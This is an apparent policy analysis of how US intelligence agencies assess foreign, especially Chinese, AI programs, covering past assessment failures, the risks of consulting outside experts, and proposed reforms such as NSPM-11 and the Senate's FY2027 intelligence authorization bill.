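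The barriers to outside advice did not cause the mistake, because the specialists had security clearances and had examined the evidence. The estimate gave weight to the number of agencies on each side, so three or four agencies without centrifuge expertise could outweigh the one that had it. The CIA's use of contractors also shows a risk of seeking outside advice. An analyst who already believes that a Chinese laboratory has overtaken OpenAI could consult several researchers and report only the opinion of the one who agrees.

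Directive 205 now requires analysts to identify and cite what they learn from outsiders in finished reports. This helps readers see that an expert was involved, but not whether other experts were consulted and disagreed. To prevent selective citation, an agency could choose the experts before it knows their views and record every answer.

### Bird flu and the Biological Sciences Experts Group

The choice of experts was also a problem in assessments of biological weapons. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments use scientific knowledge, examined this problem in *International Security* in the winter of 2013–14. Her main case was a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity,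 which advises the American government, recommended that journals leave out key details in case terrorists copied the work. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported publication.

To judge the danger of publishing data on new disease strains, officials needed to know how hard it would be for another laboratory to repeat the experiments, and whether any terrorist group wanted to repeat them and had the skills. Intelligence agencies should have been able to help with the second question, but they joined the discussion only after the board had made its first recommendations, according to The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016).

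The Belfer Center's policy brief blames the way agencies find and use experts. Analysts of biological threats had only "limited and ad hoc relationships" with scientific advisers. They had almost no contact with social scientists who study how laboratories work, including how much skill published methods leave out. As a result, the brief argues, assessments paid too much attention to what was technically possible and too little to whether a particular group could do it. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel's article for the CIA's journal, warned that such blind spots could lead to intelligence failures.

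The agencies did have a formal way to get scientific advice. The presidential commission that reviewed the tubes case in 2005 recommended an advisory group for biology, and ODNI set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group soon afterwards. According to FAS, the original plan was for 12 scientists from outside government, supported by a larger network. They would help agencies design experiments, plan collection and interpret results, but they could not write intelligence assessments or collect information themselves. The National Counterproliferation Center managed the group, and officials didn't disclose who its members were.

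This arrangement solves several of the problems above, because the agency clears the scientists once, before it needs them, and can then show them secret evidence within days. But a panel of 12 can't cover every branch of biology, and members who only advise can't make sure that an assessment reflects what they said. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the panel's advice improved any assessment. *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that ODNI answered a request for records about the panel by saying it couldn't release a single fact about what the panel had done.

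The study is more than a decade old and concerns biology, so it doesn't show how agencies consult AI researchers today. But biology and AI have a similar problem with tacit knowledge. A panel of only model builders might correctly say that a Chinese military laboratory could train a planning system, but miss that its officers would never trust one. The panel would also need members who study China's armed forces and AI companies.

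### The case for keeping the barriers

Leaks can get sources killed. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. An engineer who told the CIA about a failed training run would be in similar danger, and the agency might need years to find a replacement. If a laboratory learned that the NSA was reading its messages, it could change its systems within days and cut off the agency's access.

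The risk of a leak increases with each person who knows a secret. If each person had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 5 percent with five people and almost 40 percent with 50. The real chance is unknown and differs from person to person, but the added risk is a good reason to limit access even when everyone involved is honest.

AI experts may also be riskier to consult than most, because foreign spies are already interested in their employers. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Employees can be a threat too, as the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets shows. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported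 that the leading laboratories were at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND designed that level to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the two above it to stop operations by capable states. An agency that sends a revealing question to an engineer's work account should therefore assume that Chinese hackers might read it.

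The same day, The New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters couldn't verify either newspaper's report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches amid AI security* (2026), and it is unclear whether the hackers reached classified information. If they did, secrets are less safe on the agencies' own networks than officials had assumed. That would be a reason to improve the agencies' defences, but not to send secrets to companies that may be easier to break into.

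### How much analysts can ask in the open

These dangers apply only to questions that contain secrets, and many questions about machine learning can be asked without them. The Cipher Brief article therefore calls for regular, mostly unclassified exchanges with companies. Almost all the technical confusion over DeepSeek in January 2025 concerned a public paper and a model anyone could download, so an analyst could have asked an outside expert about it without mentioning anything secret.

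| Question | Can an uncleared expert help? |
|---|---|
| Is V3's stated cost consistent with its size? | Yes, from the public report |
| What usually goes wrong when a laboratory trains with four bits per number? | Yes, as a general question |
| How large a model could a laboratory train with its hidden stock of chips? | Yes, if the analyst keeps the number of chips secret |
| Is this intercepted training log genuine? | No, the expert has to see the log |
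| Is this source telling the truth about a failed run? | Only in part, because the telling details could identify the source |

An analyst with a question about hidden chips can ask an expert for a method instead of an answer. The expert could work out what a laboratory might do in 90 days with 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 chips. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did during V3's training, those chips would provide about 1.6, 8 and 40 times V3's training compute. The expert could add that very large runs tend to waste more of each chip's time. Back at the office, the analyst would compare these results with the secret number of chips.

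An agency can also hide its interest by asking about everything. If a group of outside researchers reviewed every important Chinese release in the week it appeared, a question about Moonshot would not reveal any special interest in the company. An analyst who called the same researchers only when an intercept arrived would reveal much more, even if each question sounded innocent.

Nobody has published a count of how many of the agencies' questions could be asked this way, so the claim that most of them could be rests on examples. The exceptions are also important, because they include many questions about unreleased models and smuggled chips. An analyst could check the intercepted message without revealing it, by asking several researchers how four-bit training tends to fail and comparing their answers with the message. If they matched, the message would be more believable. If they didn't,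 the analyst would still need someone with a clearance to judge whether the message was false or the laboratory had found something new.

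## Which reforms have been made or proposed, and would they work?

American reform has come in two main packages, because a president can order the agencies to study foreign AI more closely but only Congress can fund the work or change the law. Trump signed the first package, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. Most of the other measures are in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill (S. 4615) that the committee approved by 14 votes to 3 in May.

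The bill has no effect unless both houses of Congress pass the same text. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) lists AI and open-source intelligence among that version's priorities. Congress sometimes attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defence bill, as it did for 2025. Doing so again would make these reforms part of a much larger dispute, since the House passed its 2027 defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

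### Making foreign AI a priority

In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the reform aimed most directly at the problem, the White House orders the DNI to prioritise foreign AI. The order covers everything from chips and data to finished models, as well as how foreign governments use and regulate them. The State Department must also plan how to share the DNI's findings with allies. Agencies never have enough satellites, linguists and analysts for every request, so prioritising foreign AI shifts attention to it from other subjects.

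The memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), dealt mainly with foreign spies who targeted American AI and chip companies. It gave officials 90 days to review the national intelligence priorities so that they would get better at detecting these spies. An agency could have done that well and still known little about what DeepSeek could build.

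| | October 2024 memorandum | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI | Foreign AI technologies, uses and policies |
| Task | Review priorities and recommend changes | Prioritise collection and analysis |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |
| Progress reports | Every year for at least five years | None required |

The new order covers the right subject but puts less pressure on officials to act than Biden's did. The White House set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for eleven other tasks in NSPM-11, such as updating the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, but set none for this one. Biden's deadlines did not guarantee results, though. His 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office. The first annual reports were due that July, and Trump later rescinded the whole memorandum.

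More detailed orders may be secret. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that covered adversaries' use of AI, and NSPM-11 called for a new annex within 90 days. An annex could list the Chinese laboratories to follow and specify how many analysts to assign to them.

The public wording also leaves some doubt about which programs count, because it refers to technologies, uses and policies "that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness. In 2023, DeepSeek was a hedge fund's research project with no obvious military use. A manager short of analysts could reasonably have left it off the list. An order to follow every foreign laboratory near the frontier, threatening or not, would have given the agencies a reason to study DeepSeek by mid-2024, when its V2 model set off a price war.

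Most of NSPM-11 is about how the agencies themselves use AI. GovExec (2026) says it reflects a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting frontier AI too slowly. Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and both want Congress involved. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the parts about responsible use. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main elements into law and to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation. Legislation would also protect those elements from the next president, who could rescind NSPM-11 as easily as Trump rescinded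 its predecessor.

### Finding and training people

The White House's hiring order in NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers. A House subcommittee complained in 2020 that agencies weren't using such powers enough, so the order addresses a real problem, but it provides no extra money. Biden gave a similar instruction in 2024. He also told agencies to use faster security clearances where appropriate, and ordered senior AI officials to form a committee on recruiting and keeping specialists. The NSPM-11 hiring order doesn't mention faster clearances or a committee.

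NSPM-11 also gave the DNI and the Pentagon 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and introduce an AI curriculum for national security staff. The course is supposed to teach them to use AI systems properly and understand what frontier models can and can't do. A good course could prevent some of the mistakes of January 2025, such as comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with an American company's total spending, but it couldn't give anyone experience of training a large model. An agency could test the course by asking graduates to check the claimed cost in a new Chinese technical report.

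The same deadline applied to an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of people outside government who would help with AI problems when needed. By then, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, only had to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve. A few planning meetings might be enough to comply, so OPM could meet the deadline without giving analysts anyone to call.

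How much the reserve would help analysts depends on details that the White House left open. OPM must coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security but only consult the DNI, which suggests that assessing Chinese models was not the reserve's main purpose. If members receive clearances when they join, an analyst could show one of them an intercept within days, as was possible with the biology panel of the 2000s. If they have to wait for clearances until an agency needs them, the help may come eight months late. Members employed by AI companies would also have conflicts of interest. Retired researchers would have fewer, but their knowledge would go out of date.

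The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would instead send intelligence officers out to learn, through a fellowship named after Ben Sasse, a former Republican senator. The CIA, NSA, NGA, DIA and National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites, would each choose two employees a year. Each fellow could spend a year at a company or other organisation that works on cutting-edge technology.

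The agencies have tens of thousands of staff but may need only a few dozen people who have trained models, so ten fellows a year could be enough to matter. If every fellow went to a frontier AI laboratory and none resigned, the program would supply 30 such people in three years. However, the fellowship covers any advanced technology, and the NRO may prefer to send its people to satellite companies. If only three of the ten went to AI laboratories each year, reaching 30 would take ten years, and by then the first fellows' experience would be badly out of date.

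The bill addresses the old fear that staff sent away for training won't come back. Afterwards, a fellow would have to serve for twice the length of the fellowship or repay its costs. But a leading AI company could easily cover the repayment for someone it wanted to keep, and after a one-year fellowship the obligation would last only two years.

The companies would also have to agree to take part. A laboratory with foreign customers may not want them to know that CIA officers work in its offices. It might keep the fellows away from its unreleased models, from which they would learn the most. A fellow who does get that access may become attached to the company. After a year at Anthropic, for example, an analyst would be unusually good at interpreting the company's evidence of distillation but might be slower to question it.

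### Showing secrets to outsiders

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence argues in its report on the bill that faster clearance decisions or one-time read-ins for leading AI companies and researchers would "dramatically enhance" the government's ability to counter foreign threats involving AI. A one-time read-in lets someone see particular classified information on a single occasion. For example, a researcher who had promised secrecy could read an intercepted training log in a secure room and say whether it looked genuine.

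The committee has found one-time read-ins to selected military programs valuable for understanding how the Pentagon defends American spy satellites. The risks are higher with AI researchers, who return to companies that Chinese hackers are trying to enter. But the agency would be showing one document to one researcher, which is much less dangerous than giving that researcher regular access.

The remark about read-ins is an opinion in the committee's report, and the bill doesn't provide for them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives a narrower instruction. It tells the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, an ODNI office that works against foreign spies, to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers about threats and for gathering what they volunteer in return. Under that strategy, an official might tell an engineer that Chinese hackers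 had got into the company's network and never ask what a Chinese laboratory could build. Read-ins would be at least as useful for discussing what the laboratory could build, but the committee doesn't propose them for that purpose.

The committee is also uneasy about interim clearances and other approvals that bypass the normal standards, and in the same report it asks the DNI for a yearly account of them. The first would cover every year from 2017 to 2026 and show which agencies gave such access, for how long and why. This would show how often agencies already give outsiders quick access, but it might also make cautious officials less willing to approve future requests.

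The bill's most detailed measure on working with companies is a three-year pilot program at the NSA's AI Security Center. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the NSA to give AI developers intelligence about foreign attempts to exploit their systems, including distillation. The NSA would remove details that could expose a source, or show the intelligence only to company employees with clearances. Anything a company shared in return would be exempt from public records requests and would keep its trade-secret protection.

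These protections could improve the evidence on distillation, because competing companies would have less to fear from sharing their records, and the NSA could compare those records with its own intercepts. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell which claims the NSA had confirmed and which it had taken from a company.

Only developers that supply AI to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department would qualify for the pilot, so a company that refused such work would be excluded even if it knew a great deal about Chinese users. If Anthropic lost all its defence and intelligence contracts because of its dispute with the Pentagon, the pilot would exclude the source of the most detailed public evidence on distillation. The bill does forbid the NSA from excluding a qualified developer because of its political views.

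The NSA can start working with companies before Congress acts, because NSPM-11 already ordered the agency, the DNI and two departments to form security partnerships with willing companies by 3 October. The White House said these partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence and helping companies vet their employees. The bill would mainly add legal protection for the companies and a final report to Congress on whether the sharing worked.

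Another provision would have the AI Security Center open a subsidised test-bed, a secure computing facility where academic and company researchers could study AI security. They could test unreleased models if the developers agreed, and the NSA could restrict their publications only to protect classified or proprietary information. Chinese companies would be unlikely to provide unreleased models, but the researchers could presumably study Chinese open-weight ones. The main benefit for intelligence analysis may be that NSA staff would get to know people who test models professionally.

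The test-bed could be hard to pay for. The Senate Intelligence Committee tells the NSA to rely as far as practicable on resources provided under an executive order that Biden issued in 2023. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

A less noticed part of the bill could help connect intelligence analysts with the government's model testers at CAISI. It tells the DNI to seek an agreement with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, for an intelligence office at Commerce's headquarters. The office would mainly protect the department from spies, but its director would also set up ways for Commerce experts, including those without clearances, to share their knowledge with the intelligence agencies. An analyst unsure what a benchmark score meant could then call the office. The target date is 1 January 2028, which is slow for this field. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who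 voted against the bill, called the office a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence community, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report.

### Building a new centre

Other reformers want a new organisation. In 2020, researchers at CSET proposed a national centre to monitor foreign science and technology, mainly from open sources. SCSP has proposed a centre for techno-economic intelligence, which would study foreign technologies and the companies and money behind them. Either would need funding from Congress.

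DeepSeek shows why such a centre might help. The clues included a hedge fund's chip purchases, a Chinese-language interview and a paper on saving memory, and a single specialist was unlikely to notice all three. A financial analyst, a China specialist and a machine learning researcher working in the same office would have had a better chance of putting them together.

If the centre did mostly unclassified work, it could start new employees without waiting for clearances and let them publish. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited strong researchers on similar terms. But the centre would not see intercepts, so it could say little about hidden chips or unreleased models. If it were inside the intelligence community, it would have access to classified intelligence but would face the usual problems with clearances and recruitment.

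The main objection to a new centre is that it wouldn't create new experts. If it hired six of the CIA analysts who best understand machine learning papers, the government would have no more analysts than before. Officials might also ignore its work. SemiAnalysis had published reports on DeepSeek for months before January 2025, and officials in Washington were still surprised. A centre would therefore do more good if the National Intelligence Council had to consult it on every AI estimate and explain any disagreement.

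The House bill's emphasis on open-source intelligence could achieve some of this without a new centre, as long as the money goes to analysts who can judge technical papers and not only to collecting more data. The 2026 defence act instead told the Pentagon to set up an AI futures steering committee. Its main job is to prepare the Defense Department for AI systems more advanced than today's, so it is more likely to read assessments of foreign programs than to write them.

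### What the same bill would take away

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would add fellowships and pilot programs but close several parts of ODNI. One is the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help agencies find and adopt commercial technology. The DNI would have 90 days after the bill became law to shut it down. The closure would matter more for getting AI tools to analysts than for assessing Chinese laboratories, though staff who regularly talk to technology companies are useful contacts for both.

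The committee's report gives no reason for ending the unit. The Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, argued in 2025 that ODNI had grown far beyond the small coordinating office Congress intended, and the bill's other closures fit that view. A small unit that duplicates work in the larger agencies may not be worth keeping. The public record doesn't show how much the Innovation Unit achieved, so neither side can prove its case.

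The bill would also end ODNI's Foreign Languages Program within 90 days. This could harm assessments of Chinese AI more directly, because the agencies already have too few people who can read both Chinese and machine learning papers. The CIA and NSA could still train their own linguists, and machine translation has reduced the need for some of them. But if the agencies don't replace the program, fewer people will be able to catch mistranslated technical claims.

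The National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence officers and has a school for scientific and technical intelligence, would move from ODNI to the National Defense University. The DNI had already decided to transfer it, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supports the move. But the committee says "many unanswered questions" remain, including whether the DNI will help pay for staff and research and whether ODNI employees can still attend. It wants a written agreement on these points within 90 days of the bill becoming law. If the two sides settle them well, the move may change little. Even a one-year lapse in scientific teaching would do more harm, because the agencies would be trying to introduce an AI curriculum at the same time.

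The bill's limit on ODNI funding for non-profits that take foreign money could affect universities as well as think tanks. Apart from the exemption for the closest allies, it covers any tax-exempt charity that "has received or expects to receive" support from a foreign government, with no minimum amount or time limit. Many private American universities have the same tax status as think tanks, so one that once accepted a small grant from the German government could be excluded from ODNI-funded analytic work.

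The Senate Intelligence Committee also explicitly applies the restriction to the National Intelligence Council's power to contract with outside experts. That could make it harder for the council to pay an AI researcher at such a university to help with an estimate. Other agencies could still pay the researcher from their own budgets, and the council could ask for free advice. The committee's report doesn't explain the restriction, but the sponsors presumably fear that foreign governments could buy influence over American intelligence. Requiring experts to disclose foreign funding would address that fear without excluding so many.

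### Would new demands outrun the analysts?

The bill's largest new requirement is that the intelligence community deliver a written assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses the export of American model weights, advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The same requirement would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The National Intelligence Council would lead the work with the CIA, the NSA and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

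The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence argues that one bad export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years. The committee says it knows of no formal process that gives the president and Congress a full assessment in time, although Congress already requires one for comparable exports. This is a good argument for assessing a sale of 100,000 chips to a country with weak controls on resale.

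But the bill's definition has no minimum order size, so a licence for ten servers would require the same kind of assessment. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists ten subjects for each one, including the buyer's links with China, the likely uses of the technology and what would happen if it were passed on. The workload would depend on how many licences Commerce grants and how long each assessment takes. If an analyst works 46 weeks a year, the number of full-time analysts needed would be roughly:

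| Licences a year | Two weeks' work each | Six weeks' work each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 7 |
| 500 | 22 | 65 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones could be higher or lower. But even 22 analysts would be a large commitment for the National Intelligence Council, whose parent office may have shrunk to about 840 people after cuts in 2025 and 2026. The bill would also give the council other AI work, including a study of how frontier models could introduce errors into military targeting.

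Not all of these analysts would need to understand machine learning. Someone who studies smuggling can judge whether a buyer is likely to resell chips. But the few people who understand model training would be needed to assess how much the technology would help China catch up, which is one of the hardest subjects. Managers would then have to choose whether those people assess next month's licences or read the paper released with the latest Chinese model.

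The council could save much work by writing one assessment for each country and updating it when a new licence came up, because about seven of the ten subjects, such as the strength of a country's export controls, concern the recipient more than the shipment. Congress could also limit the rule to large orders and to model weights. Together, these changes would make the objection much weaker. Analysts would otherwise probably copy old text into new reports to meet the deadline.

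The 90-day period could also delay diplomacy. If Trump and Xi agreed on joint AI rules at a summit, the United States might have to wait three months to formally join the agreement, even if negotiators had settled every detail. CNAS's plan has the opposite problem. It would give the Commerce Department only 72 hours after a model's release to assess it, though most of that burden would fall on testers rather than intelligence analysts.

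The committee's report asks that each new assessment be unclassified, unlike most intelligence work, with a secret annex if necessary. If officials also published the assessments, outsiders could at last read a series of detailed judgments about AI and compare them with what happened.

### Can the DNI advise on policy and stay independent?

Since October 2026, Clayton has led the White House's AI task force as well as the intelligence community. Nobody outside government knows whether an intelligence warning about DeepSeek went unread in January 2025, but a DNI who helps make AI policy can ensure that the next warning reaches the policymakers who need it, and knows which questions they are trying to answer.

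Analysts may hesitate to contradict a policy their own chief supports. Suppose the task force tells Trump that American companies are a year ahead, so they could delay six months for safety and still lead. A national intelligence officer then drafts an estimate that puts the lead at three months. Even without an order from Clayton, the officer might add another round of review, describe the evidence as weaker than it is, or move the figure to a footnote, because everyone in the building knows what the DNI has told the president.

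An agency's right to record an alternative view in a joint estimate gives some protection, but only if the agency takes part, and the CIA reportedly stayed out of some of the council's assessments.

The Senate bill would help somewhat by writing the main rules of Directive 203 into law. Under the Senate Intelligence Committee's text, the DNI could add to the standards but not contradict them. Most products of 300 words or more would need a section explaining their sources, assumptions and uncertainties. Agencies would have to measure how well analysts followed the rules, which would let Congress compare offices.

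Under these rules, it would be easier to detect a badly argued paper than one that was never written. A DNI who found the size of China's lag inconvenient could never ask for an estimate of it and still comply with every standard. Items written for the President's Daily Brief would not need the explanatory section, though they may influence the president most. The DNI would also be one of the officials responsible for measuring compliance.

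The export assessments would put the DNI in an especially awkward position. Under the bill, the intelligence community would judge whether each export would "reinforce United States artificial intelligence dominance," which is largely a question about American companies and policy. Clayton would have to submit that judgment while leading a task force with its own views on the same companies. Congress could leave the question to the Commerce Department instead. It could also require the National Intelligence Council to send its AI estimates to the intelligence committees and the DNI at the same time, so that someone outside the DNI's control could see any later changes.
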